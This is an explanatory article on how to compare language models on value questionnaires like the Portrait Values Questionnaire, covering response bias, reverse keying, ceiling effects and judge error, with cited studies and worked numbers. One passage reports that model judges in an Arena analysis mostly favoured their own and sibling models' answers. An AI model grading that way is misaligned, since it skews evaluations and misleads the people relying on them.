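# Comparing AI models on value questionnaires when the questionnaire is biased

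## What is compared when two models answer the same value questionnaire?

A value questionnaire is a set of statements or choices whose answers are combined into scores for values such as benevolence, tradition or power. Psychologists developed these questionnaires for people. Researchers now also give them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compare their scores. The score gap between two models is one model's score on a value minus the other's score on the same scale.

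A model's answers to questions written for people may well have little to do with values. Defenders of using these questionnaires often argue that this hardly matters for comparisons, because every model gets the same flawed questions. Whether that argument holds depends on what goes into a score.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The theory distinguishes ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence concerns the welfare of people one meets often, while universalism extends to all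 people and to nature. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible goals next to each other and conflicting goals opposite, so power and achievement are opposite universalism and benevolence. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

The PVQ measures values indirectly, by having respondents read short portraits of other people and judge how similar each person is to themselves. A portrait for self-direction reads "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and one for power begins "It is important to him to be rich". Respondents pick one of six labelled answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", which researchers code from 1 to 6. The scale deliberately has four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions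 and an Introduction* that people in pretests used the "like me" side more often, so extra options there separate respondents better.

The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values, and a value's score is the mean of its three ratings. Take two imaginary models, A and B, and the value benevolence-caring, which concerns devotion to the people one is close to. Suppose A rates the three portraits 6, 5 and 6, and B rates them 5, 4 and 5. A's score is 17/3, or 5.67, B's is 14/3, or 4.67, and the score gap is one point. (Researchers commonly go on to subtract each respondent's average over all the items, a step they call centring.)

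Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the construct, the attribute that the researcher wants to measure, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. An invented example of a reverse-keyed item for tradition is "She sees no point in keeping up old customs". Before averaging, the researcher flips the ratings of reverse-keyed items, so that on a scale from 1 to 6 a rating of x becomes 7 − x.

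The flip helps expose response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the question. Suppose A's weight on tradition should score 4, but A rates everything one point too high. On a forward-keyed item, A gives a 5. On a reverse-keyed item, A gives a 4 instead of a 3, and the flip turns that 4 into a 3. The mean of 5 and 3 is 4, the correct score. With two forward-keyed items, the mean would have been 5, and no one could have told from the answers that A's habit of rating high had added a point.

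The PVQ has only forward-keyed items. Schwartz describes each portrait as showing a person for whom the value is important. Even a negatively worded item such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" counts towards conformity. The scoring instructions for the *Twenty Item Values Inventory (TwIVI) & Ten Item Values Inventory (TIVI)*, two short forms of the 40-item PVQ, state that there is no reverse scoring. A model that tends to give high ratings will therefore get high raw scores on every value. Some people also rate most values as highly important, while others keep to the middle of the scale, and Schwartz considers it critical to correct for this difference before comparing individuals or groups.

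### Getting a model to answer

Researchers give a model the questionnaire in a prompt, the text it responds to, and they choose the wording. For *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Their prompt told the model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each portrait matched "the personality style they wanted you to have", rather than how much the portrait was like the model. They submitted all 57 items together, ten times per model in separate browser tabs, and averaged each model's runs into one profile.

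The team then compared these profiles with the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) had used the same data to check the PVQ-RR itself. All four models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on achievement and power. Their scores on benevolence and conformity differed from one another. A discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best separates known groups, could distinguish the four models by their profiles.

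That is decent evidence that the profiles are reproducible, but it doesn't show whether a difference between two profiles is a difference in values. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues looked for a link to behaviour using two mental-health dilemmas that pitted universalism against power and self-direction against tradition. All 80 answers matched what the profiles predicted. But all four models gave the same answers, so the dilemmas cannot show whether differences between the models' profiles correspond to differences in behaviour.

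*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) kept closer to the human wording. In their basic prompt, the researchers asked "how much the person described is like you" and told the model not to explain its reasoning. They gave each prompt to six models 300 times at each of two temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word; at zero the model nearly always produces its most likely answer.) With the basic prompt, GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first among the 19 values and benevolence-caring 18th. People ranked them 16th and first, respectively. Models also gave inconsistent ratings to items for the same value. When the researchers instead told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, the average rankings came close to the human one. The instruction therefore affects the results, and a comparison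 of A with B describes their answers under one instruction.

If A gets all 57 items in one prompt, its first 39 answers are part of the context for its 40th. A researcher can avoid this by opening a fresh context for every item. Rozen and colleagues tried item-by-item prompting with Meta's Llama models and found no significant differences, which suggests that sharing a context matters little for those models.

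A larger and more recent comparison uses a different questionnaire. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes, to 106 models, one question at a time. They embedded each question in 625 situational backgrounds, which comes to about 150,000 queries per model. From the answers they computed a list of ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's original values:

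v = Σ_q w_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a | q) φ(a)

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and φ(a) represents that answer as ten numbers. The weights w_q set the keying, with +1 where agreement counts toward a value, −1 where it counts against it, and 0 where the question is unrelated to it. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry.

The resulting profiles differ considerably. The leading values were universalism, hedonism and benevolence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, achievement, stimulation and conformity for Claude Opus 4.6, and stimulation, hedonism and universalism for GPT-5. Gemini's profile was 1.51 units from the human average, GPT-5's 0.97 and Claude's 0.61, compared with a human baseline of 0.53. These numbers depend on human judgements about which values each survey question expresses. Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer value priorities from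 particular attitudes, because any one attitude can reflect several values.

### What "a model's value" can mean

Model A values tradition more than model B if, across many questions and settings in which tradition competes with something else, A's answers favour tradition more. This describes a disposition and need not be a claim about A's inner life, just as calling a glass fragile describes how it would behave under many different knocks and implies nothing about what it feels. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues write of "value-like" constructs and deny that the models possess human-like values. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that its judgements reflect across diverse contexts. A disposition is enough for both accounts. The latent position, written θ, is where a model stands on such a disposition. Researchers cannot observe θ directly,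 so they infer it from answers.

This fits Schwartz's account, in which a value such as honesty matters at work, in sport and among friends. A model might not have values in this sense. If A favours tradition only when it rates portraits, it has no general position on tradition for the questionnaire to measure.

There is some reason to doubt that a questionnaire compares the models' dispositions. *STONIC* (2026) gives an average ten-value profile for each of four ways of questioning models. Power came tenth in three of the profiles and eighth in the other, which looks like a real disposition. Universalism came second in one, sixth in two and ninth in the last, although the four averages covered different numbers of models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 14 models, *STONIC* found a median rank correlation of only 0.04 between a model's PVQ profile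 and the profile from its free-text responses to situations.

People do better on a roughly similar check. Among Israeli students, Schwartz found correlations between 0.44 and 0.67 when he measured power, security, conformity and tradition with both the PVQ and an older questionnaire of his. His figures are not strictly comparable with the one from *STONIC*, because he correlated scores across people for one value at a time, while *STONIC* correlated scores across values within one model. Two questionnaires also resemble each other more than either resembles free text. Still, I don't think it is safe to assume that A has a single position on tradition that any sensible set of questions would find.

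### Errors, levels and gaps

Even if model A has a latent position, its score can differ from that position because of random error, which changes from run to run, or systematic error, which recurs in every run.

Random error is easier to handle than bias. Setting the temperature to zero reduces it but does not eliminate it. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. Averaging repeated runs works better. If model A's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of ten independent runs has a standard error of about 0.16, and the average of 300 runs has one of about 0.03. Subtracting one model's score from the other's does not reduce random error, because the two models' errors are independent. If both models' scores vary equally, the gap between their ten-run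 averages has a standard error of about 0.22, which is larger than that of either average.

Systematic error does not shrink with repetition. If A rates everything half a point too high, it does so in every run, and more runs only make the wrong number more precise. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on a task that has right answers, predicting the emoji that belongs to a tweet. They asked each question five times and compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with how often it was right. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency exceeded accuracy by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and by 0.39 for GPT-4o. The size of this gap does not carry over to value questionnaires, but the problem is worse there because they have no answer key. A researcher can see that A is consistent but has no direct way to check whether its score is right.

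The level of A's score on benevolence-caring, 5.67, describes A alone, and it is accurate only if the systematic error in that score is small. The one-point gap describes A relative to B. If the questionnaire adds a full point to both scores, the correct values are 4.67 and 3.67, so both levels are wrong but the gap is still one point. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy gives everyone the wrong weight but still shows how much heavier one person is than another.

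The defence of comparing models is that any bias in the questionnaire is a shared bias, a systematic error that shifts the scores of all the compared models equally. This argument is stronger than it may look because it requires only that the bias is shared. It does not require showing that the PVQ works on language models, knowing the size or source of the error, or believing that models have anything like human values.

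*Relative Bias* (2025), a framework for measuring bias rather than values, scores each model by its distance from the average of its peers and warns that the scores are "not meant to be interpreted in isolation". Didenko and colleagues asked twenty models to choose between pairs of legitimate courses of action. They found that changing the framing moved absolute scores by more than 20% of the scale but left the models' rank order the same, and they argue that a good benchmark should preserve that order.

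When A and B answer the same questionnaire, they get the same wording, but the error can still differ because it depends on how each model responds to that wording.

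## When does a shared bias cancel out of a score gap?

Suppose that model A's latent position on tradition is 4.2 and model B's is 3.7, on a scale from 1 to 6. Assuming these numbers makes it possible to follow an error through the subtraction. If the questionnaire adds the same amount, c, to both scores, the gap is

(θ_A + c) − (θ_B + c) = θ_A − θ_B

With c = 0.8, A scores 5.0 and B scores 4.5. Both scores are 0.8 too high, and the gap is still 0.5.

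The errors can cancel even if they differ between items. Suppose a flattering portrait of a traditional person adds 1.5 points to both A's and B's ratings, while a clumsily worded one takes half a point off both. Each error cancels when one model's rating is subtracted from the other's. Identical wording gives some reason to expect this, because a flattering portrait will probably raise both ratings. It gives much less reason to expect errors specific to one model to cancel. If A tends to rate everything high and B doesn't, giving them the same portraits doesn't remove that difference.

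### Scoring models against their peers

Some researchers build the comparison into the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observes that a model's score on a test usually means little by itself and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. The *Relative Bias* framework turns this into a procedure. In one version of it, a language model acts as judge and grades each answer from 1 (neutral or direct) to 10 (strongly biased, evasive or censored). A model's score is then its average distance from its peers:

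D = average over questions of |s − s̄_peers|

Here, s is the model's grade on a question and s̄_peers is the mean grade of the other models on the same question. If the judge grades every answer one point too high, s and s̄_peers both rise by one, and the gap D between them stays the same. This comparison also doesn't require defining an unbiased answer, which helps on political topics, where people disagree about what that is.

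The researchers asked eight models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek R1 deviated strongly from the others when accessed through DeepSeek's own website, but not when run on Amazon's servers. The researchers then asked 100 questions about sensitive topics in US politics and found no significant deviation for any model. A judge that graded DeepSeek's style harshly would have produced a deviation on both topics. Comparing the gaps on the two topics therefore guards against an error that affects only one model, provided the error is the same on both.

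The method can't detect a lean that all the models share, and its result depends on the choice of peers. Most of the peers here came from Western developers, and the researchers acknowledge that a different set could have changed the result for DeepSeek. Because D uses absolute distances, it also drops the direction of a deviation. A model whose grades scatter evenly above and below its peers' can get as high a D as one that always leans the same way.

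Some direct evidence supports the relative reading of values. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test in which eight models chose between two options in 18 value dilemmas. Translating the dilemmas into English shifted the models' profiles by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six choices, but left what the paper calls the relational structure intact. So the change of language seems to have affected the models in much the same way. Such a test would not detect an error that is present in both languages and differs between models.

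### Unequal shifts

Now let the error add 0.8 to A's score and 1.5 to B's. A scores 5.0 and B scores 5.2, so B appears to value tradition more although its latent position is half a point lower. With separate shifts c_A and c_B, the gap is

(θ_A − θ_B) + (c_A − c_B)

which comes to 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The order reverses whenever B's extra shift is larger than A's true lead.

Only the difference between the two models' errors changes the gap between their scores. Suppose model A's true score is 0.5 higher than model B's. If the questionnaire raises A's score by 1.4 and B's by 1.5, the observed gap is 0.4, which is close to the true one. If it raises A's score by 0 and B's by 0.7, the order reverses. A questionnaire that is badly wrong about both models can therefore give a better comparison than one that is exactly right about A and moderately wrong about B. Evidence of a large bias doesn't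 count against a comparison unless there is also evidence that the bias differs between the models.

Bias can shift models' scores unequally even when the same instrument scores all of them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis by the Arena team, which runs a website where people vote between two models' answers. The team had twelve models judge 1,460 of these contests and found that most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. When such a judge compares its own answers with a competitor's, the error is larger for one side.

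### Stretched scales

An error can also compress or stretch the scale. Suppose each score is λθ + c, where λ is a stretch factor that both models share. The constant c cancels as before, but the gap becomes λ(θ_A − θ_B). With λ = 0.4, the true gap of 0.5 shows up as 0.2. The order is right as long as λ is positive, but a researcher who doesn't know λ can't recover the true size of the gap. A negative λ reverses every order. This happens if every item on a scale is reverse-keyed and someone forgets to flip the ratings.

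Language models that grade other models' answers provide an exact example. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives the share of a model's answers that a judge marks as correct:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

In this formula, θ is the share of answers that are actually correct, q₁ is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Rearranging gives p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), which has the form λθ + c. The judge's accuracy sets λ, and a judge that guesses at random has a λ of zero.

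*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones, so that λ is 0.85. Suppose a new version of a product raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured improvement is 1.7 points instead of 2.0, which is harmless for most purposes. But if the judge accepts only 87% of the new version's good answers, three percentage points fewer than for the old version, the real improvement shows up as a decline of 0.25 points.

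When the bias stretches the two models' scores by different amounts, the gap also depends on where the models stand on the scale. Suppose A's score is only half as far from the midpoint of 3.5 as its latent position, while B's score equals its latent position. If their latent positions are 4.2 and 3.7, their scores are 3.85 and 3.7, so the true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.15. If both positions are one point higher, the true gap is still 0.5, but the scores are 4.35 and 4.7, so B leads. If both are one point lower than at first, A leads by 0.65.

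Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. He compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a judge from the company Mistral put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3), and a second judge put it 11.5 points behind. The judges were far better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The Mistral judge's λ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler also tried a standard correction that estimates each judge's error rates once and applies them to both models. Because the error rates differed between the models, the correction made the estimates worse, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, respectively.

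When two models score nearly the same, even a small difference in error between them can change which one appears to be ahead. On the mathematics questions, Gemma led the other model by only 0.3 points. The two judges put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, even though the measured differences in λ were small enough to be due to chance.

These results come from judges grading exam answers. The algebra also applies to value questionnaires, but the numbers don't, because a questionnaire score is made up of the model's own ratings. Both models answered the same questions and had the same judge, yet the errors did not cancel. Fiedler could see this because he had an answer key, and a researcher without one would report the models in the wrong order.

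### Ceilings

An identical shift can also reverse the order of two models, because rating scales have limits. Suppose models A and B rate two items on a scale with a maximum of 6. A's positions are 6 and 4, and B's are 5 and 4.8, where 4.8 means that B answers 5 in four runs out of five and 4 in the other. The shift adds one point to every rating, up to the maximum of 6.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Mean |
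|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the shift | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| B, without the shift | 5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| A, shifted and capped | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B, shifted and capped | 6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Model A led model B by 0.1 without the bias and trails by 0.4 with it. The bias pushed both models upward equally, but A was already at the top of the scale on the first item, so its score there couldn't rise. B had room on both items and gained the full point on each.

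On a single item, a shared shift with a cap can turn a lead into a tie but can never reverse it. A lead in the average score can reverse, because two models with similar averages can lose very different amounts at the cap. A's ratings are uneven, so the cap lowers its average more than B's.

This matters in practice for the PVQ because a model that rates generously will often reach the maximum rating of 6. The two imaginary models from the earlier example rated the three benevolence portraits 6, 5, 6 and 5, 4, 5. If a change of prompt pushed every rating up by a point, capped at 6, the first model would score 6, 6, 6 and the second 6, 5, 6. The gap between their average ratings would fall from one point to a third of a point, even though the prompt pushed both models equally.

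Averaging creates another problem, even when no answer is wrong. Coding the labels from 1 to 6 assumes that neighbouring labels are equally far apart, which they may not be. Suppose A answers 6 and 3, for a mean of 4.5, and B answers 4 and 4. If the top labels are closer together, so that "very much like me" should count as 4.8 instead of 6, A's mean falls to 3.9 and B is ahead. Although both models used the same scale, which one scores higher depends on the spacing the researcher assumed.

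### Response bias and keying

Response bias is a shift that belongs to the model, so it is the error most likely to survive the subtraction. How much of it survives depends on the mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe a respondent's rating of one item as

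x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, b is the response bias, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Noise averages out over many ratings, so we leave it out. A forward-keyed item then gives θ + b, and a reverse-keyed item gives 2m − θ + b. Subtracting the reverse-keyed rating from 2m to flip it gives θ − b.

The flip thus restores the construct to its proper direction and turns the response bias around. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the mean over the whole scale is

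(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

Subtracting B's score from A's gives

score gap = Δθ + (1 − 2p)Δb

where Δθ is the true gap and Δb is A's response bias minus B's. The second term disappears if Δb is zero, meaning that the two models have the same response bias, or if p is one half, meaning that the keying is balanced. Otherwise some of the response bias stays in the raw gap.

If the latent positions are still 4.2 and 3.7, but the response biases are 0.8 for A and 1.5 for B, then Δb is −0.7.

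| Share of reverse-keyed items (p) | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 | 4.45 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | +1.2 |

With only forward-keyed items, the gap has the wrong sign. With exactly one reversed item in seven, the two models would tie. With a quarter of the items reversed, A is ahead, but by less than a third of the true gap. Balanced keying gives the correct score for both models and the correct gap. Using only reverse-keyed items is no better than using only forward-keyed ones, since it more than doubles A's true lead.

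The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so p is 0 and all of Δb enters the raw gap. Such a gap is defensible only if the models have equal response bias. Evidence from personality and risk questionnaires, including Meyer and colleagues' own, suggests that response bias differs considerably between models.

The same model covers questionnaires that ask for a choice between two labelled options, where b might be, for example, a tendency to pick option A whatever it contains. If the option that expresses tradition is always labelled A, this tendency always raises the tradition score. If that option is labelled A in half the questions and B in the other half, the tendency raises the tradition score as often as it lowers it. Meyer and colleagues point out that researchers have paid less attention to this in choice tasks than in rating scales.

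Balanced keying solves a narrower problem than the table may suggest. Meyer and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple, and it has no term for a habit of choosing extreme answers or the midpoint. Balanced keying does not remove a stretch factor, because flipping an item also flips the stretched position. The scale's upper limit can also keep a bias from cancelling. If a model's latent position is 5.5 and its response bias is +1, its forward-keyed rating would be 6.5, but the scale stops at 6. Its reverse-keyed rating is 2.5, which becomes 4.5 when flipped. The mean is 5.25, a quarter of a point too low. Reversing items also does not remove a bias that changes direction with the item, such as a preference for answers that look good.

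### Size, sign and ranking

Researchers use score gaps to make claims of different strength. "A scores half a point higher on tradition than B" depends on the size of the gap, while "A values tradition more than B" depends only on its sign. A leaderboard of twenty models implies an order for every pair.

The size of the gap between any two models is the hardest of these to preserve. The bias must shift both models' scores equally without stretching the scale, and neither model's scores can be cut off at the ends of the scale. If both models' scores are stretched by the same known factor, the researcher can correct for this by dividing the gap by that factor.

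The observed gap can have the right sign even if the two models' errors are only roughly equal. If A's true lead is 0.5, A still scores higher as long as the errors differ by less than 0.5. A limit on the difference between the errors is also easier to defend than exact equality. Suppose there is good reason to think the errors differ by at most 0.7. An observed gap of 1.0 then means a true gap between 0.3 and 1.7, so the observed sign is correct. An observed gap of 0.4 could come from a true gap anywhere between −0.3 and 1.1, so either model could have the higher true score.

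A ranking is correct if the score gap between every pair of models has the right sign, whatever its size. Twenty models make 190 pairs. If their latent positions are spread evenly over one point of the scale, neighbours are about 0.05 apart, and an error that differs between two neighbours by 0.06 can swap them. The top and bottom models, a full point apart, will stay in order. A ranking can therefore be mostly right but have the third and fourth models in the wrong order. This helps explain a result by Dorner and colleagues, cited in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, that a judge's bias can disturb a ranking even when the judge is highly accurate.

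*BanglaBBQ* (2026) contains results that separate these claims. It tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer, which is a different subject from values, and its researchers repeated the test with three wordings of the prompt. In English, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 depending on the wording, and in Bangla from 0.141 to 0.402. So the size of the score was unstable. Every score was positive, and GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash under every wording, so that the sign of this gap held up. It did so only just, since under one Bangla wording the scores were 0.141 and 0.140. The ranking of three models did not hold up. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was the least biased of them in Bangla under the first wording and the most biased under the second. (Some of those runs went through different serving software, which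 may explain part of the change.)

If the score gap between A and B has the same sign under three prompts, that is decent evidence that the differences in wording don't determine the sign. But A could still have a stronger response bias than B under all three prompts, in which case the gap would keep its sign and might still be wrong.

### What shared questions do for random error

Using the same items has a second advantage, which people easily confuse with the cancellation of bias. It often makes the gap more precise.

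A questionnaire contains only some of the questions that it could have contained. Three other portraits for benevolence-caring would have given somewhat different scores. If A and B answered different portraits, chance differences between the two sets would add to the uncertainty of the gap. When they answer the same ones, a portrait that is easy to agree with raises both scores, and much of its effect drops out. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a large pool and gives the variance of the gap over n questions as

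Var(gap) = [Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)] / n

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a question, and Cov, their covariance, is positive if A tends to score high on the same questions as B. Treating the scores as independent leaves out the last term and makes the gap look less certain than it is. In Miller's example, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5, so the covariance is 1/24. Including the covariance term reduces the sum in the brackets from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller prints 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired analysis in general and notes that the variance can fall to zero if the two models' scores are perfectly correlated.

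The gain applies only to the choice of questions. Run-to-run noise is independent between the models, so it adds nothing to the covariance.

Several versions of one question should not be counted as independent questions. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions could triple the standard error of a score. Zhang and colleagues asked each World Values Survey question with different situational backgrounds. The versions of each question form such a group, so together the queries carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions would. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach, including its treatment of related questions, from two models to many.

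Pairing is worthwhile, and it requires no extra data when the models have already answered the same items. It also lets a researcher examine the gap item by item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same average difference can come from small differences on most items or from a few large reversals. For example, two models could differ by one point on all three benevolence portraits, or by three points on one portrait and not at all on the others. The average gap is the same, but in the second case it may reflect something peculiar about that one portrait.

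Pairing the items changes the uncertainty around the gap, through the covariance term, but does not change the gap itself. Any systematic difference between the models' errors therefore remains in the gap. Adding questions would not remove it either, as Schultzberg notes for biased judges.

An estimate of a score gap can be precise but inaccurate. For the benevolence ratings of 6, 5, 6 and 5, 4, 5, the standard error of the one-point gap is about 0.47 if a researcher treats the two sets as independent. A paired analysis uses the differences between the ratings, which are all 1, so the estimated standard error is zero. But the ratings would be the same if the two models had the same latent position and the first rated everything one point higher. The gap would then be entirely bias, and the paired standard error would still be zero.

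## Do models share the same response bias?

The difference between two models' raw PVQ scores is free of response bias only if both models lean towards high ratings by about the same amount. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from personality and risk questionnaires.

### Personality and risk questionnaires on 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 language models 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five come from the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The other 24 measure willingness to take risks, through either self-description or choices, such as those between lotteries. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 20,993 people to the personality inventory and from 1,507 people to the risk instruments. Forty-six of the models were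 open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other ten were proprietary and included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The researchers presented each item to each model in a fresh context, at temperature zero and with the wording that people had seen.

The personality inventory has almost as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. If respondents differ mainly in neuroticism, those with high average ratings on the forward-keyed items will have low averages on the reverse-keyed items. If they differ mainly in response bias, those with high averages on the forward-keyed items will also have high averages on the reverse-keyed items.

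In the notation used earlier, a respondent's average rating is θ + b on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed items before flipping. The covariance of the two averages across respondents is

Cov = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of response bias between respondents and σ_θ² is the variance of their latent positions. A positive correlation therefore means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. This holds even if θ and b are related, because the terms that involve both cancel. If θ and b are independent, the correlation ρ also gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

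π_b = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

The correlations had opposite signs in models and people on all five traits.

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. The column for 51 models leaves out five that gave the same number to all 300 items. Those five have identical forward and reverse averages, which raises the correlation. Without them, the estimated bias share is still about 78–87%.

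Models often mishandle negation, which could have produced the same pattern if reverse-keyed items contained more negation. But using only the reverse-keyed items without negation changed the correlations by less than 0.1.

The bias share counts only differences between models, so the 81–90% excludes any bias they all share. The biases also ran in both directions, with some models leaning towards high ratings and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes the bias, but they take this as evidence against one explanation, that training models to please users makes them agree with everything. Such training should push all the models the same way.

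More capable models have less response bias. Among the open-weight models, however, size made little difference. The correlations between the amount of bias and the logarithm of a model's parameter count (the number of values it learns in training) ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was statistically significant. On an index that averages the amount of bias over the instruments with both kinds of item, the proprietary models scored 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average human. The human figure is a demanding standard because averaging many people's answers before measuring bias lets their opposite biases cancel. Compared with individual people, the proprietary models matched the median amount of bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and had about twice the median on openness and extraversion.

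Researchers often check a questionnaire by measuring how well answers to the items on a scale agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, and values above 0.7 count as adequate. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, agreement between items fell to around zero, and alpha reached −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the agreement between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The measurement model predicts this, because response bias makes answers to forward-keyed items agree regardless of their content. A high alpha on the PVQ would therefore be weak evidence that a model's ratings express its values.

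### How often an all-forward scale gets the order right

The bias share can be used to estimate how often a comparison goes wrong. The figures below are calculated from Meyer and colleagues' shares and don't appear in their paper. The calculation assumes that θ and b are independent and normally distributed across models, and it ignores random error.

Pick two models at random and give them a scale with only forward-keyed items. The observed gap is Δθ + Δb, and its correlation with the true gap Δθ is √(1 − π_b). Two normally distributed quantities with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The probability that the scale puts the two models in the right order is therefore

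P = 1/2 + arcsin(√(1 − π_b)) / π

P is about 64% with a bias share of 81% and about 60% with a share of 90%, compared with about 89% at a human-like share of 12%. A coin toss would give 50%. In a ranking of twenty models, an average of 68 to 76 of the 190 pairs would be in the wrong order at the models' bias shares, compared with about 21 at the human-like share.

These figures are averages over all pairs, and larger gaps are more reliable. But with neuroticism's bias share of 84%, even an observed gap twice the standard deviation of all such gaps has the right sign only about 81% of the time, and the best estimate of the true gap is 16% of the observed one. A researcher who reports only the largest differences between models is more likely to be right about their direction but will greatly overstate their size.

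The problem also arises with a single model. If its latent position on neuroticism is 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale, and its response bias is +1, it scores 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. A researcher could therefore make the model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to use.

### Why a balanced inventory suffers less

The share of error in a published score depends on how many items are reverse-keyed, so it is not always 81–90%. When a fraction p of the items is reverse-keyed, only (1 − 2p)b remains in a model's score, so bias contributes (1 − 2p)²σ_b² to the variance between scores. Because the factor is squared, even a moderate number of reverse-keyed items greatly reduces this contribution. The next table uses the 84% bias share for neuroticism and the same assumptions as before.

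| Share of reverse-keyed items | Bias as a share of score variance | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 73% |
| 0.40 | 17% | 86% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 93% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 100% |

The actual neuroticism scale has 27 reverse-keyed items out of 60 (a share of 0.45). Response bias therefore causes only about 5% of the variance between models' ordinary neuroticism scores, even though it dominates their answers to individual items. All five scales in the inventory have between 40% and 60% reverse-keyed items, so response bias affects comparisons of models' standard scores much less than the headline figure suggests. The perfect result in the last row is idealised because it leaves out random error and every bias that keying can't detect.

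The PVQ belongs in the first row. If models' response bias on value portraits resembled their bias on neuroticism items, raw PVQ scores would put about 63% of random pairs in the right order. Zhang and colleagues' scoring of the World Values Survey mixes the two kinds of keying, so the bias should affect it less, by an amount that depends on the mix of questions for each of the ten values.

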